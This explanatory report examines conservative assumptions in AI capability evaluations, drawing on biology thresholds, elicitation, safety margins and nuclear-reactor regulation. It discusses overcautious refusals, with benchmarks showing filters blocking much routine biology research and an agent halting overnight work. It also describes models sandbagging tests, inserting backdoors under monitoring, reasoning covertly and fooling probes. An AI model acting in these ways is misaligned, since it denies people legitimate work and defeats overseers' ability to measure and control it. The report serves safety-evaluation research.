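# Conservative assumptions in AI safety evaluations, and when better measurement of capabilities can relax them

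## What a conservative assumption is, and which capabilities are hard to measure

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone do harm on a large scale, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. These tests, called capability evaluations, are sometimes inconclusive. The company still has to decide how heavily to guard the model, and it often makes a conservative assumption, which means it proceeds as if the model had the dangerous ability.

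Biology is the clearest example. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, described it when revising its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low. Passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high either, because a model may answer questions about viruses correctly and still be little use to a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. It had to choose safeguards in the meantime, and it chose the stricter set, which it had first used in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4. The set includes classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

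An assumption is conservative if, when wrong, it overstates the risk rather than understating it. For example, if Anthropic assumes its models could help a novice and they could not, the company has guarded against a danger that did not exist. Which assumption is conservative depends on what the model does. It is conservative to assume high ability in a model that might help an attacker, but low ability in a model that monitors other models for bad behaviour, because overrating the monitor would hide a risk.

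This report uses "conservative" as a safety engineer would, for estimates that err towards overstating what a model can do. Some writers on AI testing use the word in the opposite sense, calling an evaluation "conservatively biased" when it understates what a model can do. They reason that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could produce, so testers who report just what they saw are being cautious in their claims, though they understate the danger. If a model could complete six of ten dangerous tasks and a team got it through three, these writers would call the score of three conservative. A safety engineer would call it the reverse, and would rather report eight.

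### Capability thresholds

Developers usually base a model's safeguards on commitments they have already made. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety frameworks that name certain abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an association of AI developers, describes these as abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. Each is a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger protection.

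Developers define most thresholds in words that leave much open to interpretation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets its lower biological and chemical threshold at systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering) to make or obtain, and then use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns new kinds of weapon, and a model reaches it when a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom Anthropic supposes there are some hundreds. No test score directly shows whether a model helps "significantly", and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it cannot yet specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

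Deciding whether a threshold has been met can require judgment even when the threshold includes a number. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's November 2026 statement that it had met this threshold based on its expectations of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

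OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from November 2026, proposes that laboratories share a set of thresholds based on perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text (lower is better). Developers can easily compute it during training, but it is only loosely connected with danger. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity values, and that perplexity misses the gains models make by reasoning step by step. Missing those gains understates a model's ability, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a safety threshold. OpenAI also computes its published figures with internal code, so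 outsiders can't check them.

### The four steps of a capability evaluation

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation by its output: an upper bound on the model's score on some measure of harm in a particular deployment. Evaluators reach this bound in four steps, and at each step they have to assume something that the test cannot establish.

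Evaluators begin by naming the risk, preferably as something they could in principle count. Redwood Research's example is the number of backdoors (hidden flaws that let an intruder in) that a model inserts into a company's code each month. In the biology case, it might be the share of novices who end up with a working weapon. This step assumes that the evaluators have thought of every route to harm. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) think that evaluators may be able to defend this assumption when the danger comes from people, because experts can hope to find the routes that a malicious person would find. They are much more doubtful about AI systems acting on their own, which may notice a route that no human has considered.

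Next the evaluators build a proxy task, a safe and testable task that stands in for the dangerous one. Of the options the Frontier Model Forum describes, the one that takes the least effort is to compare a new model's scores on standard biology questions with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. Evaluators who do this assume that the scores track the danger. In a bottleneck assessment, they test a skill that experts believe holds novices back, such as carrying out laboratory procedures, and assume that the experts have picked one that attackers need. In a threat simulation, novices work through an imitation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it, and the evaluators compare how often each group succeeds. The evaluators then don't have to guess which skills are bottlenecks, but they still have to assume that the imitation is close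 enough to the real thing, and they need many more people and much more time.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to do as well as it can on the proxy task through careful prompting, tools or further training. The evaluators assume that they have come close to the model's limit. If they have missed a better way of prompting, a dangerous model gets a low score. When the concern is misuse by people, they can replace this optimistic assumption with a conservative one by testing against an adversary stronger than any they expect to meet. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that testers might use a version of the model without safety training and be able to train it further, while the public gets only monitored access. Redwood Research imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. If that team cannot get dangerous help from the model, a single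 attacker probably cannot either.

The last step is to extrapolate from the proxy to the real risk. In the experiment Redwood Research uses as an example, a red team (people who play the attacker) prompted models to slip backdoors into practice programming problems despite monitoring. The researchers then used the results to make a deliberately high estimate of how many backdoors the models might insert in actual use. Such an estimate can become too low if someone later finds a better way to prompt the model or gives it better tools, so Redwood Research suggests repeating the evaluation as methods improve. A developer can do that and act on the result as long as the model stays secure on its own servers, but it loses that option once it publishes the model's files for anyone to download.

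Developers who want to know about their next model have to extrapolate even further. They look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous one, and plan to stop if a model displays them. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this depends on a gap in time and computing power that is wide enough for somebody to notice the precursor before the dangerous ability appears. Nobody has a method for predicting the size of that gap, or whether there will be one.

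### Ruling in and ruling out

Evaluators rule an ability in when they show that a model has it, and rule it out when they show, with stated confidence, that the model falls below the threshold. Failure at a proxy task rules out the dangerous ability only if the proxy is necessary, meaning that anything able to do the dangerous task could also do the proxy. Success at the proxy rules the ability in only if the proxy is sufficient, meaning that anything able to do the proxy could also do the dangerous task.

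Being able to answer quick biology questions is plausibly necessary for a model to guide someone through virology, but it is far from sufficient. Tests made of such questions could therefore only ever provide evidence that the risk was low. While models failed them, a developer could make that argument, but once models passed, the results no longer supported a conclusion either way. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

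Ruling out a capability is also statistically harder than demonstrating one. One genuine success shows that a model can do a task, while failures only lower the upper bound on its success rate. If a model fails all of 30 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, because a model with that rate would fail 30 times running in about one of every twenty such series (0.905 to the power of 30 is roughly 0.05). It takes about 300 straight failures to bring the bound down to 1 per cent. That bound covers only this task with this prompting and these tools, so a better prompt would need a new series of attempts.

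Further testing can resolve uncertainty by confirming a suspected danger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company had earlier judged that its model Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, one of the thresholds in its framework. By September 2026, after more evaluations, it had concluded that Astra did. With suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing each step.

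Evaluators tend to infer too much from a model's failure on proxy tasks. Barnett and Thiergart find this in the standard workflow, where evaluators who cannot get a model to do well on the proxy tasks conclude that it is unlikely to have the dangerous ability, without stating the assumptions that would justify that conclusion. They want regulators to make developers list and justify those assumptions, and to halt development where the justification is inadequate. This would write a conservative assumption into law, because a model would be presumed dangerous unless its developer could make the case that it is not. The standard would be hard to meet, since, according to the paper, developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions well.

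### Why some capabilities are hard to measure

A capability is hard to measure when no available test lets evaluators say with confidence whether a model has it. The reasons vary, and several may apply to the same capability.

Sometimes the real task is too dangerous to try. Evaluators can't responsibly ask novices to make a pathogen to see whether a chatbot helps, so they watch novices carry out harmless procedures and infer whether it would help with the dangerous ones.

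A test can also take longer than the gap between model releases. The laboratory studies that Anthropic describes took so long that more powerful models were available by the end, and even a clear result would have been about a model the company had already surpassed. Money and better experimental design can ease both of these problems, but they help less where the difficulty lies in the model itself.

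A model may withhold an ability during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model scores badly on a test of evading its monitors, it may be bad at evading them, or it may be withholding the ability because revealing its methods would help developers block them.

Evaluators can train a model on the test task to bring out an ability it may be withholding, but the training may teach the ability instead. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that evades safety testing by responding to a trigger, the appearance of "2024" in its prompt. A model trained to do this will probably learn it easily, but so, most likely, would GPT-2, a small and primitive model from 2019. Success after training is therefore weak evidence of what the model could do before. Evaluators can avoid teaching the ability by making the training tasks less like the test, but then the model might still hold back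 on the test alone. Evaluators who are content to overstate the risk can accept training that teaches the ability, but those who hope to relax a conservative assumption need to know what the model could do without it.

A model's ability to reason without leaving a readable trace is also hard to measure. Developers rely in part on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. If a model planned sabotage entirely in its internal calculations, they would have nothing to read. OpenAI says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, and therefore wants the criteria for going beyond the first shared threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation of its argument that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

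Some abilities also have no human baseline. Evaluators worried about malicious novices can compare what novices could do with and without the model. Barnett and Thiergart observe that no such comparison exists for AI systems acting autonomously, and that evaluators would have to get close to the true limit of what the model can do. Redwood Research's example is a model that manipulates its own internal activity to fool a probe, a detector that researchers attach to a model's inner workings. No person has ever done this, so nobody knows what an ordinary score would look like, and a model that scored low on purpose might not arouse suspicion.

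## Why evaluators assume the worst, and what it costs

Evaluators who can't tell whether a model has a dangerous ability can still make a sound safety argument if they assume it does. Safeguards that stop an expert attacker will usually stop a less skilled one, so the argument for releasing the model still holds if the model is weaker than the company assumed. An argument that relies on the model being weak is more fragile, because it fails as soon as somebody finds a prompt or tool that brings out more ability.

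Assuming the worst also leaves a developer less room to pick favourable evidence. If an attack requires four separate abilities, all of them hard to test for, the developer could argue that its model is safe by showing that any one of the four is missing. But if the model has all four, and each test has a 10 per cent chance of missing the ability it tests for, the chance that at least one test wrongly passes the model is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent, provided the tests err independently. With ten abilities it would be 65 per cent. Even an honest developer can make this mistake, by running several weak experiments and building its case on the one that comes out well. Evaluators who assume the model has all four abilities can ignore these results and put their effort into one test of something easier to observe, such as whether the classifiers block a set of dangerous requests.

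In Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, Buck Shlegeris argues that evaluators should often assume the worst about properties that are hard to evaluate, partly because this keeps the method clean. He has since become less attached to the idea.

Conservative assumptions also give regulators a rule they can check. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends turning guidelines into hard standards wherever possible, such as the aviation rule that a navigation system must place the aircraft within a circle of 10 nautical miles' radius at a specified reliability. The paper derives a similar rule for AI from an early Anthropic commitment. A model is probably safe if it cannot copy itself and survive on the internet, or if the company has secured the model's files and closely monitors what the model does on the company's servers. A regulator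 who assumes that the model can copy itself only has to check the second condition, and inspectors have far more experience checking security and monitoring than judging what a model might be able to do.

A regulator could also deal with selective evidence without assuming the worst. Clymer and colleagues suggest that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and that the regulator weigh it against the developer's argument, as a court would. They take the idea from Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the crash of a British military Nimrod aircraft, which proposed that safety arguments focus on finding possible failures. This could spare users some unnecessary restrictions, but the critics would need to put in about as much expert effort as the developer, and the regulator would need to be able to judge between them.

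### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have made a conservative assumption of this kind since the nineteenth century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that an encryption system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The mathematician Claude Shannon put it as "the enemy knows the system". Redwood Research, which draws the parallel with AI, also quotes the computer security researcher Steven Bellovin, who was told by a former US National Security Agency official that the agency's designers assumed the Kremlin would receive the first unit of any new device.

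The designers could not measure how much an opponent knew, and a leak might go unnoticed for years. So they assumed that the opponent knew everything except the key, and made security depend entirely on the key, which they could change.

The parallel with AI is imperfect. Cryptographers lose little by making this assumption, because good ciphers need no secret beyond the key, but AI developers have nothing quite like a key. If they assumed a model could do anything, they could not show that any safeguard was sufficient, so they have to choose which abilities to assume and which to measure. They may also be better able than the American designers were to control what the other side learns, since they decide what goes into a model's training and what it can see while it works. Assuming full knowledge of the safeguards may therefore be too pessimistic for some models.

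### Safety margins

Evaluators can also be conservative by measuring an ability and requiring the result to stay well short of the danger point. Clymer and colleagues build this into the safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. They suggest an acceptable probability of, for example, 0.1 per cent over the period of use. The simplest safety case, which they call an inability argument, is that the model could not cause a catastrophe even with every restriction removed. Developers support it by showing that the model fails proxy tasks, and strengthen it by showing a safety margin.

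To test whether a model could carry out a real-world cyberattack without human help, evaluators prepare a series of easier versions of the attack and find the hardest one the model can complete. The margin is the difference in difficulty between that version and the real attack. Clymer and colleagues prefer to measure dangerous abilities on a continuous scale because a pass/fail test would not show how far the model was from passing.

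The margin has to be large because a model can become more capable after the test. Users may write better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps) than the red team did, since the red team is unlikely to have found the best scaffolding for every task. The model may also learn from its interactions with users. A developer that has published the model's files can no longer withdraw it, so the margin has to cover whatever anyone might do with the model later.

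Clymer and colleagues rate the inability argument as potentially strong but say it becomes harder to make as models grow more capable. A model able to automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably also have some dangerous abilities, such as earning enough money online to keep itself running. Developers could then no longer show a margin between the model's abilities and dangerous ones. They already can't show one with quick biology tests.

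The European Union has made safety margins part of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The chapter doesn't give a figure, but it does list what the margin must take into account:

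- changes in the source of the risk, such as improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment;
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as poor elicitation or a record of inaccurate results from similar assessments;
- safeguards that may not work as intended because someone gets round them or switches them off.

The reference to past accuracy lets companies base the margin on evidence. A company whose earlier evaluations repeatedly underestimated its models could use the size of those errors to set its current margin.

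Before releasing a model, signatories also have to describe their margins to the EU's AI Office and state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. The code's introductory recitals endorse the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed with the available data. They also call for methods that lower biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and they allow a company to use a simpler method than the most advanced ones if it can conclusively rule out the risk. A company can therefore relax a conservative assumption within the code, but it first has to produce the measurement that justifies doing so.

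### False alarms in biology

Developers' filters against biological misuse also block people doing ordinary research. A scientist and a would-be attacker may ask many of the same questions, as Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out, and an attacker can split a project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks.

Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, measured how often this happens. They wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 tasks that concealed a hazard, and gave them to 16 combinations of a model and the software it runs in. One routine task asked for short proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research. One hazardous task asked for help producing a protein that could be identified as toxic only by analysing the attached file. The systems refused between 7 and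 74 per cent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the hazardous ones, and nearly all the systems refused routine tasks at a higher rate.

Most of the refusals came from the providers' filters, which can block a request before the model processes it. GPT-5.5 itself declined only 4 per cent of routine tasks, for instance, while OpenAI's filter blocked 40 per cent. Systems that refused more of the routine tasks also refused more of the hazardous ones (correlation 0.91), which suggests that the same alarming vocabulary triggered both kinds of refusal. Making such a filter stricter would catch more hazardous tasks but also block more legitimate work.

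Wintermute and several of his colleagues work for biotechnology companies, which have an interest in fewer refusals. They also wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, so the filters' poor record on these tasks doesn't show how well the filters would stop a careless attacker. They claim only that refusing the routine tasks is stricter than the safeguards scientific journals already use, not that the tasks are perfectly safe. Even so, a filter that blocks antivenom research and lets a hidden toxin through hinders legitimate users a good deal for the protection it gives.

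*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts came in sets of three, each asking for the same kind of work on a harmless target, a borderline one and a dual-use one (useful for both research and harm). Refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent across the models. These are not false-alarm rates, because a careful developer might well want its model to refuse some of the prompts, but they do show how little companies agree about where caution should end. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's service than through the others, with an uncertainty range of roughly 6 to 78 when the researchers allowed for similarities among answers from the same model. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason code, which the researchers take as a sign of standard refusals rather than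 case-by-case judgment.

Models that refused more often were not reliably better at telling which requests to refuse. Weidener and colleagues measured this with Youden's J, the rate of correct refusals minus the rate of mistaken ones. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh in how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use requests, so any extra caution seems to have added no protection on this test.

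Biologists increasingly let a model run a chain of steps, from predicting a protein's structure to checking a finished design, and a refusal at any step stops the whole chain. A user on OpenAI's forum describes such a case in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, though the account is unverified. The user had left the company's Codex agent to work overnight on a research task before a deadline, and it stopped with a notice that eligible researchers could apply for special access.

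Safeguards can also interfere with the measurements that might justify relaxing them. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of practical biology skills, three Claude models each refused more than half of the attempts at a task on designing DNA fragments. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at another task, which involved evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The testers had disguised the purpose of that task, and the models were right to be suspicious. But an outside evaluator with access only to the public versions can't tell how well these models would have done if they had tried, and someone who bypasses the safeguards might learn this before the evaluator does.

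Developers can reduce false alarms without deciding whether the model is dangerous, by making its safeguards more precise. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screening tool for genome-writing plans that refused none of 288 legitimate ones. The plans were variations on fixed templates, so the result does not establish that the tool would refuse fewer than 1.03 per cent of real plans, the bound that 288 independent samples would support at 95 per cent confidence. The developers also found and corrected two kinds of wording outside the set that caused false refusals. The result does not show how many hazards the tool catches, since a filter that let everything through would also have refused none of these plans. To test for both false refusals and missed hazards, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* sorts prompts into those that models should refuse to everyone,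 those they should answer only for verified researchers, and those they should always answer.

Some of the other harms are harder to measure. According to the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), no expert-backed guidance exists on which biological data poses a meaningful risk, so some developers guess which viral data to leave out of training. A virologist may then find the model less useful without ever seeing a refusal. Security researchers, like biologists, need to ask questions that an attacker would ask, but there seem to be no published figures for legitimate cybersecurity work comparable to those for biology. False alarms could also lead people to disregard warnings in the longer term.

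### Safeguards that a worst-case test undervalues

Conservative assumptions can also lead researchers to work on the wrong safeguards. Suppose a cheap detector catches most misbehaving models but fails against one that has full information about how the detector works. If evaluators assume that every model has this information, the detector scores close to zero, and a team that chooses projects by such scores will drop it. But the first models to cause serious trouble may lack this information, and the detector could have prevented a lot of harm from them.

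Redwood Research acknowledges this drawback and would still devote most of the effort to the worst case, with some extra weight for cheap safeguards that do badly in it. This is sensible, but it brings back a judgment that the conservative assumption was supposed to remove: someone has to estimate how likely it is that a model lacks the knowledge, and there is no clean test for that.

### Margins that multiply

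Several modest safety margins can multiply into an extreme one. Suppose evaluators estimate the yearly harm from a model by multiplying five quantities: how many people would attempt an attack, what share of them would use the model, what share of those would get past the safeguards, how much the model would raise their chance of success, and how much damage a success would do. The evaluators think each estimate could be too low by a factor of 3, so they triple each one to be careful. Each step looks reasonable, but the final figure is 3⁵ = 243 times their best estimate.

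If the five errors are independent, they are unlikely all to be large and in the same direction. Suppose each quantity has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding three times its best estimate, and the uncertainty is log-normal, so that each estimate is as likely to be too low by a given factor as too high by it. The product then has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding about 12 times its best estimate (3 to the power of √5), because independent errors partly cancel out. The evaluators' figure is about twenty times that. The true value would exceed their figure in only about one case in 8,500, a far stricter standard than the one in twenty they applied at each step.

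The size of the margin could easily determine whether a company releases a model. If the best estimate of the harm is one hundredth of the acceptable limit, the model passes comfortably with a margin of 12 but fails with a margin of 243.

The smaller margin is justified only if the errors are independent. If one mistake causes all five, they rise together. For example, evaluators who prompted the model badly throughout may have underestimated how many people would choose to use it, how often users could persuade it to bypass its safeguards and how much it would help. In the extreme case, where the five errors are perfectly correlated, 243 is the right margin for a 5 per cent risk. A developer that wants a smaller margin therefore has to show that its uncertainties have separate causes. Nuclear engineers reduced their accumulated margins with best-estimate analysis, which uses realistic values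 and accounts for the uncertainty separately.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess safety-critical systems can formally assume the worst about what they don't know while still using what they do know. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to self-driving cars, where test results alone are rarely enough. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car causes fewer than one fatal accident in 10 billion miles, a company would have to drive it about 30 billion miles without one. At the time of the paper, Waymo had driven a little over 20 million miles.

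The company also has other evidence, such as careful checks of the car's emergency braking system. Engineers can use Bayesian statistics to combine this with the road tests, but they normally need a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing. Few engineers can justify that much detail, so they tend to choose a mathematically convenient curve, which adds assumptions nobody has defended. Those assumptions hardly matter when there is plenty of data, but they can determine the result when a test has produced few or no failures.

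In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only the part of the prior that they can defend, such as 80 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Infinitely many prior distributions fit this statement, and the method uses the one that makes the system look worst given the test results. Zhao and colleagues prove that this worst distribution puts all of the probability on two failure rates.

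To see how this works, suppose the engineers need to show that the rate is below 1 in 100, and the system gets through n trials without a failure. The worst distribution puts the 80 per cent at exactly 1 in 1,000, the highest rate that their statement allows for the good case. It puts the remaining 20 per cent just above 1 in 100, where the system is too unreliable but still has the best chance of getting through the test. The engineers' confidence that the system is good enough is then

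0.8 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ).

This reaches 95 per cent after 173 trials, whereas a classical calculation that ignores the earlier evidence requires 299. (The classical 95 per cent means that an unacceptable system would pass the test at most one time in twenty, while the Bayesian figure is the probability that this system is acceptable.) If the engineers' prior statement is about a rate of 1 in 1,000, the Bayesian method cannot give them any confidence in a stricter rate, however long the test runs.

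Zhao and colleagues warn that what counts as conservative depends on the question, and that a careless attempt at caution can produce an overconfident answer. For example, an engineer who is 80 per cent confident that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 might assign the other 20 per cent to the worst case, a system that fails every time. Before any testing, this gives the most pessimistic possible forecast of failures. But a single successful trial rules out the worst case and leaves the engineer certain that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

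AI evaluators can make the same mistake if they imagine a dangerous model as a brilliant one. A brilliant model would do well on almost any proxy task, so a low score seems to rule out danger. But a model just above the capability threshold might also score low, and the evaluators would wrongly pass it. They should imagine the least capable model that is still dangerous when checking whether their test would catch a dangerous model, and the most capable model that the evidence allows when estimating how much damage a model could do.

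### When company evaluations are not conservative

Zach Stein-Perlman objects that companies' evaluations often err in the other direction and make models look weaker than they are. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), he found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seldom explained why their results supported the claim that their models were not too dangerous. OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of its four biology tests, but the company still placed it just short of being able to give novices meaningful help, and didn't say what result would have changed that judgment. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4 did not need the stricter safeguards it was applying to Claude Opus 4, and repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet was less capable, but Stein-Perlman says a model can be less capable than Opus and still be dangerous.

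Stein-Perlman's other complaint is poor elicitation. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, had already got 0.51 from the older model, though Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the success rate on one set rose from 5 to 100 per cent. Stein-Perlman accepts that Meta's model was not dangerous, but Meta could not have known this from its own results.

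Even the number of attempts allowed makes a large difference to the score. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its test of AI research skills, then about 0.72 after it recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Anthropic had earlier planned to count a task as passed if the model managed it once in ten attempts, reasoning that someone could probably improve such a model easily. This rule is conservative and requires only extra computing time. Anthropic later went back to single attempts on its AI research tasks.

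Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison, and the models he discusses are now old. But others found similar problems in the same period. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that Google published dangerous-capability results only for a version of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards in place. A model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it, so such results reveal little about what an attacker could get by removing the safeguards. Bowen and colleagues add that even tests without safeguards give only a lower bound on the risk. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, wanted evaluations to provide reliable upper bounds. In a call for proposals that closed in 2025, it worried that the field was not mature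 enough for the decisions that governments and companies were basing on it. Later that year, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) still called for more openness about chemical and biological tests.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to what potential attackers could do. If elicitation still falls short, the safety margin is supposed to cover the difference, but a company can't choose a suitable margin unless it knows roughly how large that difference is.

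None of the companies seems to have answered Stein-Perlman publicly. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, one commenter partly defended Anthropic, arguing that a model can do very well on current tests and still be of little practical use, because the tests do not require long-term memory or continued learning. On this view, a company is right to demand very high scores before it calls a model dangerous, and weak elicitation matters less. But the commenter could not see why Anthropic would then treat one of its two models as possibly dangerous and not the other. Stein-Perlman himself was unsure how much good better evaluations would do, because he did not expect the results to have much effect on what companies did.

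The defence may be right that the tests prove little, but that doesn't make the evaluations conservative. Easy proxy tasks can make a model look more dangerous than it is, and poor elicitation can make it look less dangerous. The two errors might cancel out, or either might be much larger than the other. A company that has measured neither error can't tell whether its result overstates or understates the danger.

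## Nuclear reactors: how measured uncertainty replaced fixed assumptions

In the 1970s, US nuclear regulators made companies analyse a loss-of-coolant accident using a set of worst-case assumptions. Over the next three decades, as evidence accumulated, they let companies replace many of these assumptions with measurements. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and the water that carries heat away from the fuel escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, called decay heat, so each plant needs an emergency system that pumps in more water.

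Companies cannot test an emergency cooling system by breaking the main pipe of a working power station, so they have to show by calculation that it would work. *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the limits. The most important is that the calculated temperature of the cladding, the thin metal tubes that hold the fuel, may not exceed 2,200 °F (about 1,204 °C). Hot cladding reacts with steam, so the regulation also limits how much of it may oxidise (17 per cent of its thickness at any point) and how much hydrogen the reaction may produce. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool.

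### The assumptions in Appendix K

The Atomic Energy Commission, predecessor of today's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), adopted these rules in January 1974 after a formal hearing. It also prescribed how to do the calculation, in what is now *Appendix K to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations. The appendix contains about 40 required and acceptable features, according to an NRC staff paper.

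Analysts must assume that the reactor was running at 102 per cent of its licensed power before the accident, in case its instruments were reading low. They must also set decay heat at 1.2 times the values in a draft industry standard from October 1971. Decay heat is proportional to power, so the two assumptions together put it 22.4 per cent above the standard's value for the licensed power (1.02 × 1.2 = 1.224).

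Other assumptions concern the cooling. Analysts must assume that the most damaging single failure has disabled part of the emergency system. In some accidents they must also treat all the emergency water injected in the early phase as lost. Once the calculation shows the fuel's surface drying out in that phase, they may not assume that water wets it again before that phase ends, even if the calculated conditions suggest it would.

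This caution was reasonable because in 1974 the regulators had little experimental evidence about which inputs mattered most. They knew some of the assumptions described an unlikely accident, but not how far the combined result was from a realistic one.

### What the experiments showed

Over the following years, the NRC, the industry and several foreign institutions ran experiments to find out. They built some test rigs to study a single process, such as steam cooling a bundle of rods, and others to imitate a whole accident on a small scale. At the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility in Idaho, engineers simulated large pipe breaks with a small working reactor.

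Linebarger, of the contractor EG&G Idaho, reported that in two of these tests water wetted the cladding again throughout the core and limited how hot the fuel became. Appendix K did not let analysts count on this kind of cooling. Analysis of a large commercial reactor suggested that the same would probably happen there, so the licensing calculations were more conservative than engineers had thought. However, the temperature sensors on the cladding helped to cool it, which made the readings too low. An upper-bound estimate for one test put rods without sensors nearly 100 °C hotter than the readings. Researchers who want to relax an assumption have to look for errors of this kind, which make the danger look smaller than it is.

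Together, the experiments suggested that Appendix K added hundreds of degrees Fahrenheit to the predicted peak temperature. According to the NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), a guide for companies, this had restricted the operation of some plants for no safety benefit. It had also led engineers at the NRC and in the industry to spend time analysing accidents with assumptions they knew to be physically wrong. The NRC thought that more realistic calculations could reduce the risk from small pipe breaks by providing a better basis for operators' guidelines. In these accidents, much depends on whether operators recognise what is happening and use the right equipment.

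### The 1988 amendment

The NRC began to accept some realistic methods in 1983, but companies still had to include everything Appendix K required. The NRC removed this restriction in *Emergency Core Cooling Systems; Revisions to Acceptance Criteria* (1988). Since then, companies have been able to either follow Appendix K or use a realistic model of the accident. If they use a realistic model, they must quantify its uncertainty and show a high probability of staying within the limits.

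The NRC had considered allowing realistic models but lowering the temperature and oxidation limits to cover the models' errors, which would have replaced one fixed margin with another. Instead, it kept the limits and required each company to quantify its own uncertainty. This gave companies a reason to gather better evidence, because they could use it to justify a smaller margin.

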